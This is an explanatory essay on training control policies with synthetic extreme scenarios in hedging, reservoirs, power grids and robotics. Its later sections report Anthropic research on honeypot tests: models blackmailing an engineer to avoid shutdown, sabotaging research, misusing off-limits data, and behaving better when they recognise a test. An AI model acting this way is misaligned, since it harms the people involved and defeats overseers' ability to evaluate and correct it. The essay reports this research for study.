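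With robots, researchers could run the full experiment now. They would train three copies of the same network, one on ordinary simulations, one on moderately difficult ones and one on extreme ones, with equal amounts of practice, and load them onto identical robots. An independent team would then choose disturbances that none of the simulators had included. The researchers would also need to measure how quickly each robot does its normal work, because a robot can avoid most falls by barely moving.

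## Does it work for markets, water and power?

Researchers can't stage a market crash, a drought or a blackout to test a policy, but they can leave a past crisis out of the training data and replay it afterwards. The tests that come closest to this cover a single crash, in March 2020.

A replay is fair only if the policy's own actions would not have changed the event. Markets, water and power differ most on this point. Electricity follows known physical laws, so engineers who know the demand, the power stations' output and the lines in service can calculate the flow on every line, even during an outage that has never happened.

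Rivers are partly predictable. Tomorrow's water in a reservoir is today's water plus the inflow, minus what operators release and what evaporates. But the inflow depends on rain, soil and upstream farmers, and hydrologists have to estimate much of that from records.

No comparable equation determines market prices, which come from people reacting to each other and, increasingly, to trained models. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting change an equilibrium shift because the interacting agents produce the distribution. This makes consequence errors hardest to avoid in markets.

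### How a hedging policy learns

Suppose a bank sells a put option, a contract that pays the buyer if a share price falls. The bank can offset this risk by betting against the share, and it has to keep deciding how large the bet should be. Hans Buehler and colleagues proposed training a neural network to make these decisions in *Deep Hedging* (2018). The bank's profit is

p + Σ over t: h(t) × [S(t+1) − S(t)] − payout

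where p is the price the buyer paid, S(t) is the share price on day t and h(t) is the number of shares the policy holds. The number is negative when the bank has sold borrowed shares.

A simulator generates thousands of price paths, the policy trades along each one, and training adjusts the policy to reduce a measure of risk. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) notes that the method also allows for transaction costs and for trading only at set times.

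### The crash of March 2020

Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021), in *Robust deep hedging*, applied domain randomisation to this problem. Their simulator moves the price by

(b₀ + b₁S) × Δt + (a₀ + a₁S)^γ × random noise

where Δt is the length of a time step. The first part is the price's average drift and the second sets how violently it moves. One policy trained with all five parameters fixed at values estimated from the last 250 trading days. The robust policy trained on paths that drew new values at every step, from ranges covering the highest and lowest estimates since September 2008. Each range comes from the record, but the simulator can draw combinations that the record lacks. The researchers mention, for example, that large values of γ and a₁ rarely occurred together.

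They tested the policies on the real share prices of 20 large American companies from 9 March to 21 April 2020. The option paid out if the average of thirty daily prices was below the starting price. The error in the table is the gap between the hedge and the payout, divided by the price of the hedge.

| Training | Crash: mean error | Crash: largest error | Calmer periods: mean error | Calmer periods: largest error |
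|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 5.89 | 12.56 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Robust ranges | 0.90 | 2.71 | 0.56 | 2.92 |

The robust policy did far better in the crash and somewhat worse in three later, calmer periods. Based on these averages, it does better overall if more than about 2.2% of periods resemble March 2020, or roughly one thirty-day period every five years. Nearly all of the benefit came from varying how much prices fluctuate. Fixing a₁ alone raised the mean error in the crash to 5.14, while fixing either drift parameter hardly changed it.

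However, the comparison favours the robust policy in two ways. The fixed policy learned from a single year, while the robust ranges drew on data going back to the 2008 financial crisis, so the test partly measures the effect of using a longer history. The error measure also divides the shortfall by the price of the hedge, and Lütkebohmert and colleagues acknowledge that wider ranges make options more expensive. A $3 shortfall counts as an error of 3 if the hedge cost $1, but 1 if it cost $3.

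He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, repeated the test in a way that avoids both problems. They set the option's price to zero in their calculations, and they added adversarial training to the policy that knew only the last 250 days. The training works as follows:

1. The policy first trains on ordinary simulated paths.
2. The program calculates how a small change in each day's price would affect the policy's loss.
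3. It shifts the prices in the harmful direction, with larger shifts on the paths where the policy is most vulnerable. A limit applies to the average shift across all the paths.
4. After 20 rounds of this, the policy trains on the altered paths, usually alongside the originals, and the cycle repeats.

The table shows the profit or loss on one option for each of five companies, with every share price scaled to start at 10.

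| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 250 days | −2.26 | −0.98 | −2.09 | −1.28 | −4.34 | −2.19 |
| Ranges since 2008 | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Last 250 days, with attacks | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Ranges since 2008, with attacks | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.37 |

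The third row is the best evidence for invented extremes in finance. A policy given one year of prices plus artificial attacks lost about as little as one whose ranges were based on prices back to 2008. The attacks helped much less when the policy already had the longer record, and they made the result slightly worse for two of the five companies.

The ordinary policy was a weak baseline, though. It lost 4.34 on Microsoft. An unhedged seller would have lost that much only if Microsoft's average price over those weeks had been 43% below its starting level, and the shares never fell nearly that far. The policy's own trades must have caused most of the loss. Neither paper's main results include an unhedged seller, so they don't show whether the robust policies were better than not hedging.

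The crash was not entirely new to the policies either, because share prices had been falling since late February and the last 250 days included that fall. All the companies went through the same crash, so their results are far from independent. If the results for 20 shares have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, they carry about as much information as 1.4 independent results.

### Pushing a generator towards crashes

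The hedging studies used simple formulas to simulate prices. Other researchers train neural networks to generate them, but ordinary training does little to make these networks simulate crashes accurately, because crashes make up so little of the data. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) adds that the networks' estimates of extreme losses can be unstable from one saved version of a network to the next. An engineer who stops training slightly earlier or later may get a different estimate of how bad a crash can be.

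Tail-GAN, a generator by Rama Cont and colleagues, addresses this by training on the losses of sample portfolios. It compares generated and real losses at the bad end of the range, so the generator has to reproduce those as well as the typical days. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) extends this with an adversary that searches for trading policies whose risk the generator gets wrong, which reduces the dependence on a fixed set of portfolios chosen in advance.

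Gamage, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, correct the output of a finished generator instead. Their method, CVaR-GPA, starts with a batch of generated samples and moves them to reduce

(difference between the generated and real distributions) + λ × (real CVaR − generated CVaR)²

CVaR is the average size of the most extreme samples, and λ sets its weight. A neural network handles the first term by comparing the generated samples with real ones. The second term pushes the generated extremes outwards if they are too mild. The program repeats both steps until the samples almost stop moving.

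Across seven generators and four datasets, CVaR-GPA reduced errors in the extremes by a factor of 9.8 on average. The datasets included returns on 25 American share portfolios and daily flows at 64 points in the Ohio River basin. These errors measure how closely the samples match recorded data, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained on the samples would lose less money. The method also takes its target CVaR from the recorded data. To produce a crash worse than any in the data, a user would have to supply a larger CVaR, which is the same unsupported choice that η-learning requires.

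### Falls that happen together

CVaR-GPA also shows why correlations are the easiest part of a synthetic crisis to get wrong. The CVaR term measures the overall size of a sample and pushes it straight outwards. If one share falls by 6% on a generated day and another by 2%, a 50% push turns these into falls of 9% and 3%. The crash is now larger, but it is no more realistic if both shares fall equally in real crises. Only the first term can correct the pattern, and Gamage and colleagues say that it often stops having an effect before the generator has learned the extremes, because there are so few examples of them.

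The shortage of examples is especially severe for correlations. Lütkebohmert and colleagues used a record of 2,880 trading days, so its worst 1% is about 29 days. For twenty shares, a generator would have to learn 190 pairwise correlations from those 29 days.

A generator could reproduce the behaviour of every individual share perfectly and still make a portfolio look almost twice as safe as it is, if it underestimates how closely the shares move together. A portfolio of 20 equally weighted shares is about 49% as volatile as a single share if the shares have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, and 90% as volatile if the correlation is 0.8.

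A common shortcut, the Gaussian copula, makes this worse. It links separate models of each share through the correlations of a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, when one share has a 1-in-100 fall, the other does too about 13% of the time. For 1-in-1,000 falls, this drops to about 5%, so the shares look more independent as the crash gets worse. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) rejected the method because it misrepresents extremes, and chose a generator that better preserved long-range patterns over time.

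Both March 2020 tests hedged an option on one share at a time, so neither tested correlations at all.

Ordinary checks may also miss errors that matter to a policy. When He and colleagues attacked a standard hedging policy with small price shifts, its loss rose 11%, from 1.93 to 2.14. The shifts hardly changed the prices' covariances or how each day's price related to earlier ones, statistics a developer might use to judge whether generated prices look real.

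### When the market reacts

In the profit formula, the price S(t) does not depend on the policy's holding h(t), so the bank can sell any number of shares without affecting the simulated price. This assumption is reasonable for a small trader, but it becomes a consequence error if the bank is large or many firms use similar policies.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market in which some traders were agents built on large language models. In one experiment, a crash with an outside cause lowered prices by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents increased the fall to 12.9%, even though the simulated exchange paused trading twice per run. Safeguards within the trading system, including hard limits, brought the fall back to 9.2%.

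The timing of trades made a large difference. When the agents traded on separate cycles of 1 to 10 minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still crashed in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

These agents had not trained on synthetic crashes, so the experiment does not measure the effect of such training. It does suggest that if many firms train on the same generator, their policies may learn to sell at the same moment and cause a worse crash than the one they prepared for. No test of a single policy can detect this danger. Including it in training would require the generator to simulate other traders' reactions too, and nobody has a reliable record of how they would react to policies that don't exist yet.

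### Reservoirs

A reservoir operator decides how much water to release without knowing how much will arrive. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied this problem at the Bansagar reservoir in India, using records from 2012 to 2019. The researchers built simulators from the data up to 2018 and trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The policies generally did much better than the baseline strategy, but one policy trained on the real rainfall record did badly when tested on real data. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the record, and they recommend training on a rainfall model instead.

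That supports using synthetic rain, but not necessarily synthetic droughts. A rainfall model fitted to seven years of data adds variety but little information about a once-in-a-century drought.

The study's flood model makes damage proportional to the 170th power of the reservoir's highest level. At around 340 metres above sea level, one extra metre increases the damage by about 65%, and five extra metres multiply it by about 12. The curve may fit past floods well, but a policy trained on much larger invented floods would be trained on the curve's extrapolations as if they were fact.

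*Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) compared ways of running a chain of dams on simulated river flows. It measured reliability by adding up how far each reservoir fell below its minimum volume:

average over scenarios of Σ over reservoirs and times: max(minimum volume − actual volume, 0)

One policy, which used a fixed safety margin, drew the water down to the operating minimum, and the level fell below it when a disruption arrived. A second policy accounted for how its own releases affect later risk. It released less water early and stayed above the minimum in both disruptions examined. The advantage is plausible because stored water is useful in almost any shortage. But the flows were simulated, so the result doesn't establish which policy would handle a real drought better.

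Water researchers are well placed to run that missing test. Reservoir operators' decisions don't affect rainfall, so researchers can replay the inflows from a real drought and calculate how any policy would have changed the water level. They would still need to estimate how farmers and cities would have responded to different releases.

### Power grids

The case for synthetic training looks strongest for the grid, because engineers can calculate the consequences of a failure they have never seen. Suppose three identical lines join a power station, a city and a substation in a triangle, and the station sends 90 megawatts to the city. The direct route has half the resistance to flow of the route through the substation, so it carries 60 megawatts and the other carries 30. If the direct line fails, all 90 go through the substation. If those two lines can carry only 80 each, they disconnect as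 well and the city loses power. (This uses a standard simplification of the full equations.)

A grid with 1,000 lines has about 166 million possible combinations of three failed lines. Historical records could cover only a tiny fraction of them, but a simulator can generate any of them. A controller can then practise rerouting power or cutting off a few customers to keep the power on for the rest.

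The equations do not determine which lines will fail together, and, as in markets, this joint behaviour is the hardest part to get right. A storm, a wildfire or a faulty safety setting can disable several lines at once, so scenarios that assume independent failures will include far too few such outages. If three lines each fail on one day in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion days. If a storm disables all three once every ten years, they will fail together about once in 3,650 days.

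The power experiments described earlier do not show whether this practice helps. Pourahmadi and colleagues tested their policy on unusually high demand, not on failed lines. Cheng and colleagues' generator reproduces past patterns of outages around Atlanta, but they did not use it to train a controller. A convincing test would be to train one controller on recorded outages and another on both recorded and invented ones, then run both through an accurate reconstruction of a real blackout that was in neither training set.

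### Searching for failure without probabilities

Planners who cannot agree on how likely a drought or blackout is have another option. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Robust Decision Making for such cases. It uses invented futures to find out when a plan fails, and it doesn't start by assigning them probabilities. A water company might use it like this:

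1. It proposes a plan, such as relying on its existing reservoir until 2050.
2. It simulates the plan in 1,000 futures with different droughts, population growth and costs.
3. It marks the futures in which the plan fails, for example because taps run dry.
4. It searches for a simple description of those futures.
5. It changes the plan to deal with them and runs the simulations again.

Suppose the plan fails in 120 of the 1,000 futures. The search finds that 125 futures have both a drought of more than three years and demand growth above 15%, and that the plan fails in 100 of those. The planners now know to worry about this combination, which is present in 83% of the failures, and the plan fails in 80% of the futures that have it.

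They should not conclude that the plan has a 12% chance of failing, because that figure depends on which futures they chose to simulate. They use probability only at the end, as a threshold. A new pipeline that costs $20 million and would prevent $400 million of damage in a failure is worth building if the chance of failure is above 5%. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 5%.

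This avoids frequency error, since no policy learns from the mix of futures. But the simulations can get the consequences wrong, and the search can't find a danger that depends on a factor the planners never varied. The method suits decisions that people make over months, while a grid controller or trading policy has to act within seconds or minutes. Engineers could train such a policy as usual, then use the same kind of search to find the conditions in which it fails.

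*Reinforcement Learning for Sociohydrology* (2024), a paper on water systems and the people who use them, suggests going further and using reinforcement learning itself for problems with unknown probabilities. It predicts that letting competing scenarios develop together would give a proper picture of the uncertainty in decisions, but it lists this among directions for future research and has not yet shown it.

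### What a fair test would need

To test whether synthetic crashes prepare a policy for a crash unlike any in its data, researchers would have to exclude both the 2008 and 2020 crises from the data used to train the generator, train the policy and choose settings such as the size of the attacks. The test should also start before prices begin to fall.

As in the cyclone test outlined earlier, they would then compare policies trained for the same length of time on the remaining history, on that history plus invented crashes, and on the full record. Comparing these policies with an unhedged seller and a simple hedging rule would show whether any of them was worth using.

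The policies should manage whole portfolios, so that wrong correlations cost money, and the researchers should report losses in dollars for both the crisis and the quiet years around it. The researchers would also have to repeat the test on crashes in different countries and decades, since twenty companies in the same crash provide little more evidence than one company.

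## Does the model learn the danger or the marks of the simulation?

A policy can score well on simulated disasters without learning anything useful about real ones. If the simulator gets the consequences of an action wrong, the policy may learn an action that works only in the simulator. If it gets the appearance of a disaster wrong, the policy may learn to recognise simulated disasters by features that real ones lack. Both errors can raise the policy's score in the simulator, so engineers have little reason to suspect a problem.

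### How training finds a simulator's mistakes

A simulator overestimates the reward of some actions and underestimates that of others. These errors don't cancel out, because training shifts the policy towards the action with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction can be high either because the action is good or because the simulator overestimates it.

Suppose a familiar action earns a reward of 5, and the simulator predicts this correctly. Ten unfamiliar actions all earn 0, but the simulator's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Each unfamiliar action has a 16% chance of looking better than the familiar one, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. When that happens, the policy picks the most overrated action and earns nothing. Searching through more unfamiliar actions makes this mistake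 more likely, and with a hundred it is virtually certain.

These errors tend to be largest where data are scarce. If they come from sampling noise, an estimate from 4 examples is 50 times as uncertain as one from 10,000. Extreme scenarios have the fewest examples, so a policy trained on them uses the simulator where it is least reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learned model should not "hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions".

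Hand-built simulators have the same weakness, but their errors come from wrong equations or missing rules rather than scarce data. The Tartu driving policy that went round stop lines through the oncoming lane was exploiting one of these errors. While ordinary training steers the policy towards places where the simulator is too lenient, adversarial training also steers the adversary towards places where it is too harsh, so the policy may learn to avoid dangers that don't exist.

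### Robots that practise inside video models

The best measurements of this problem come from robots that practise inside a video world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show after each action. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that the generated scenes depend on the robot's current policy, so errors compound along the paths the robot takes.

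Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show an example in which the video model predicts a successful grasp but the real robot fails. They say such errors grow partly because the model predicts each stretch of video from its own earlier output, so small mistakes build up. The errors also grow because the policy, as it changes, takes actions further from those in the model's training data.

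They compared two ways of training in a video model. An earlier method, WMPO, uses the model as if it were an ordinary simulator. Their own method, WoVR, adds three main safeguards:

- The model always receives the first real image along with its latest predictions, which stops the scene from drifting too far.
- Some practice runs start just before a critical moment, such as a point where the policy has failed before, so errors have less time to build up.
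- After a first round of training, the researchers record the improved policy at work and retrain the video model on those recordings.

They then tested the policies on two real robot arms, with 90 attempts per arm at tasks such as picking up a banana or folding a towel.

| Training | Success, Franka arm | Success, Piper arm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| WMPO | 64.5% | 18.9% |
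| WoVR | 80.0% | 28.9% |

Practice in an imperfect learned simulator can therefore carry over to real machines, though the safeguards seem to matter. WMPO's improvement on the Piper arm was three extra successes, which could easily be chance. In a separate set of simulated tasks, WMPO raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 50.9%, but its rate on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%, as one would expect if errors build up over time. WoVR reached 35.8% on the same long tasks.

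WoVR's third safeguard is hard to apply to unprecedented disasters because it needs fresh recordings. For the simulated tasks, WoVR trained its video model on 1,500 recordings, then added 1,000 more from the improved policy. World-VLA-Loop, another method in the survey, also feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only a changed policy reaches. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to score how likely an imagined sequence is to be wrong, then uses the score to limit the damage to the policy.

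### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The standard remedy is to lower the reward wherever the simulator is unsure of its prediction:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward for action a in situation s, u measures the simulator's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate u, engineers usually train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ.

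For example, suppose a car is sliding and five networks predict the reward for each of two actions:

| Action | Five predictions | Average | Variance (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep braking | −22, −21, −20, −19, −18 | −20 | 2 |
| Release the brake and steer | −22, −16, −10, −4, 2 | −10 | 72 |

Without a penalty, the policy learns to steer. With λ at 0.1, steering still scores higher than braking, at −17.2 against −20.2. With λ at 0.2, steering falls to −24.4 and braking only to −20.4, so the policy learns to brake. The formula applies the same penalty whether the high predictions for steering are right or wrong, so it prevents a worse crash if they are wrong but makes the policy choose the wrong action if they are right.

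*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) measured the effect of λ on a four-legged robot, using five networks to estimate uncertainty. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the learned model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2.0 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1.0 worked well. The researchers could find that value by testing the policy outside the learned model, which engineers preparing for an unprecedented event can't do.

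The penalty also works against the purpose of inventing extreme scenarios such as floods and crashes, which is to give the policy practice in situations the data don't cover. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) explains that with no penalty, the policy is the best one for the learned model but is likely to do badly in reality, while an infinite penalty makes the reward irrelevant and the policy stays close to the data. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) likewise explains that aversion to uncertainty solves the problem by discouraging the policy from entering those situations.

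In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a policy with about an hour of data from the real robot. The robot already walked competently, and the data contained no falls or collisions. The penalty helped by keeping the policy within those conditions, but such training gives a robot little chance to learn how to recover from a fall. The researchers acknowledge that the policy cannot explore beyond its data. They suggest adding simulated data where real data are insufficient, which makes the policy depend on a hand-built simulator again.

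A trainer can make the policy practise emergencies by starting each run in the middle of one. The penalty for disagreement between the networks' predictions then favours the action on which those predictions differ least, which may not be the safest. This conflict is milder when engineers know the physics well enough to keep the uncertainty low.

Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect sign of error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty in a test with a simulated hopping robot, and the variance across networks followed the model's true error most closely. But networks that learn from the same data can all make the same mistake, and if they agree on a wrong answer, the penalty is close to zero. In the cyclone experiment described earlier, all five networks trained without strong cyclones failed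 to forecast one.

### Correcting the simulator instead

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Act*, try to make the simulator more accurate where its mistakes would change a decision. They study supply chains, where a policy makes choices about orders. They argue that a simulator can be accurate on average but less accurate for rare, risky actions, and that even a small error can reverse the ranking of two actions. For example, if one action really earns 10.0 and another 10.1, overrating the first by 2% makes it look like the better choice.

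Sim2Act adds a second model, the calibrator, which gives each of the simulator's errors a weight. The two models train in turn, with the calibrator changing the weights to make the total weighted error as large as possible and the simulator then changing its predictions to make it as small as possible. This shifts the focus of training from the simulator's average error to its worst errors.

The policy then practises on groups of slightly altered versions of each situation. Training rewards actions that do better than their group's average, rather than those that best prepare for the worst case. The researchers intend this to prevent the excessive caution that worst-case training can cause.

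Tests on three public datasets compared Sim2Act with Sim2Dec, the method it builds on. The table shows results for the largest, which has about 165,000 records. The decision score is the average profit plus the share of orders delivered on time, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Sim2Dec | Sim2Act |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's average accuracy | 93.51% | 93.52% |
| Decision score, no added noise | 1.103 | 1.123 |
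| Decision score, added noise | 1.034 | 1.122 |
| Average of the worst 5% of results, added noise | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The two simulators were almost equally accurate on average, yet the policies differed clearly once the researchers added noise. This supports the claim that average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to train on. Part of the difference came from how the policy was trained. Calibrating the simulator without changing the policy's training reduced the profit loss under noise from 6.9% to 4.8%.

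However, the test provides little evidence about disasters. The noise consisted of random disturbances to the inputs or the simulator's internal state, not events such as a closed port or a failed supplier, and nobody used the policies to run a real supply chain. Rare actions motivated the method, but the accuracy gains that Cao and colleagues highlight are for common ones. For one frequent action in the largest dataset, accuracy rose from 91.50% to 91.55%. Like importance weighting, the calibrator cannot correct for a disruption that is missing from the records.

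### When the scenes look artificial

Appearance errors can mislead a policy even if the simulator gets every consequence right. Suppose a developer trains a car's neural network on real recordings of ordinary drives and on generated floods. If the generated images all have slightly unnatural textures, the network can tell floods from ordinary roads without learning what deep water looks like. Training doesn't discourage this shortcut, because it gives the right answer on every training example. Similarly, if most of the generated floods include floating furniture, as one of Waymo's does, the network may learn to identify floods by the furniture.

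In the icy-road example, suppose that every simulated icy road contains a faint visual flaw and that no recording of a clear road does. The flaw then predicts ice perfectly during training, and the policy learns to drive at full speed whenever the flaw is absent. Real ice never has the flaw, so the policy never slows down for it. The policy would get a perfect score on new simulated roads but do no better on real roads than a policy that never practised on ice.

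Engineers can check for this shortcut without waiting for a real emergency by running harmless scenes through the same generator and seeing whether the car slows down. If it does, they can add many such scenes to the training set, so that the flaw appears as often on clear roads as on icy ones and no longer predicts danger. Random textures in domain randomisation work for the same reason.

Anthropic has measured something similar in its Claude language models. It tests them with honeypots, staged situations that offer a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence before an audit. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares patterns of activity inside the model at different stages of training and labels each pattern with the concept it seems to represent. Four patterns that grew stronger on these tests during training were labeled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and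 entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

When the researchers suppressed the first of these patterns, the model behaved worse in some staged situations. In one, it had to improve a program's performance and had access to private user data marked as off limits. It normally refused to use the data, but with the pattern suppressed it did so, while stating that this broke the rules. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on signs that the situation was artificial.

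### Training on invented dilemmas

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented honeypots because earlier models did badly on them. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, including blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of invented data. The researchers measured how often it then misbehaved, averaged over three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

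| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model declines to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with more reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

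The second row is surprising because the model was trained on about 10,000 examples of the right decision in situations very like the test, yet its behaviour improved only slightly. Examples that gave reasons for the decision worked much better. In the advice data, the quality of the reasons also mattered. Anthropic had a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

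The last row is the best evidence that such training can carry over. In the advice conversations, the model faces no dilemma and only has to answer, so it could hardly have learned to recognise the test from them. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated check for many kinds of misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test itself but not on measures they had kept separate. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on invented honeypots, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were trained on a broader mix. The researchers call training close to the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it outside the test.

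Training on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not written to cover blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced misbehaviour by giving a model synthetic documents about its principles before training it on examples of good behaviour. They found that the documents affected which values the model learned from the same examples.

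These results come from researchers working with one company, and many of the tests are also invented. Passing them doesn't rule out failures that nobody has thought to test for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure by leading models in high-stakes scenarios: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

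### How much does recognising the test explain?

If a model can detect that a dilemma is staged, its good behaviour there may not reliably predict what it would do in a real one. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low at least partly because it recognised the tests.

Anthropic examined this by suppressing, one at a time, 14 internal patterns it had linked to fiction, simulation or testing. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, and how often it misbehaved with and without the suppression.

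| Test | Said it was a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Chances to commit financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second. Recognising the test could therefore account for most of the improvement between the two models on the varied honeypots, but it seems to account for little of the improvement on research sabotage. Suppressing ten random patterns caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model.

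These figures could be too high or too low. The 8–9% is the worst result among 14 patterns, most of which gave between 0% and 5%, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. But suppressing one pattern may leave the model with other ways to recognise a test. Anthropic also notes that the patterns might partly represent ethical behaviour, and that suppressing them could interfere with the model's reasoning. It concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the good behaviour. It adds that this needn't involve deliberate deception, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

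Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one group of extreme scenarios. In an explanation quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company said that the tests were many similar variants of three basic stories, and that the model clearly recognised all three. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real extreme situations.

Counting how often a model mentions a test probably understates how often it can detect one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Given a random test question and a random message from a real user, a simple measure of activity in each model's best layer identified the test question more than 70% of the time. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's answers showed any sign of recognising a test,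 and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would. Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so a model may partly be responding to those differences without representing the idea of a test.

Training on invented dilemmas is unlikely to be the only cause of this ability to recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues found the separation in two models before any training on how to behave as an assistant, and it grew stronger once that training began. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. A month earlier, the company had said it used the honeypot-style training data only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. So far, Anthropic has found only modest effects of test recognition on Sonnet 5's behaviour.

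### More varied and realistic scenarios

Supporters of synthetic training reply that developers can prevent shortcuts by varying the scenarios, so that no single flaw reliably signals danger.

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in reinforcement learning. They started with conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. Without changing the requests, they added descriptions of software tools to some of the conversations and wrote longer, more varied background instructions for them. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour on the honeypots still improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original conversations alone.

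The evidence for realism in training is weaker. Anthropic argues that developers need more realistic tests to trust the results, which makes sense when a model can recognise a staged situation. But its most efficient training data, the advice conversations, did not imitate the dangerous situation. That approach suits language models because they can learn a principle from a discussion and apply it to their own choices. A self-driving car needs a simulator with accurate physics because it can't learn how its tyres behave in deep water from a discussion of floods.

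Variety also can't remove an error that every scenario shares. A generator might produce 10,000 floods with different streets, weather and traffic, and still underestimate in all of them how easily moving water can carry a car away. To find such an error, engineers need the flooded test track or the independent generator described earlier.
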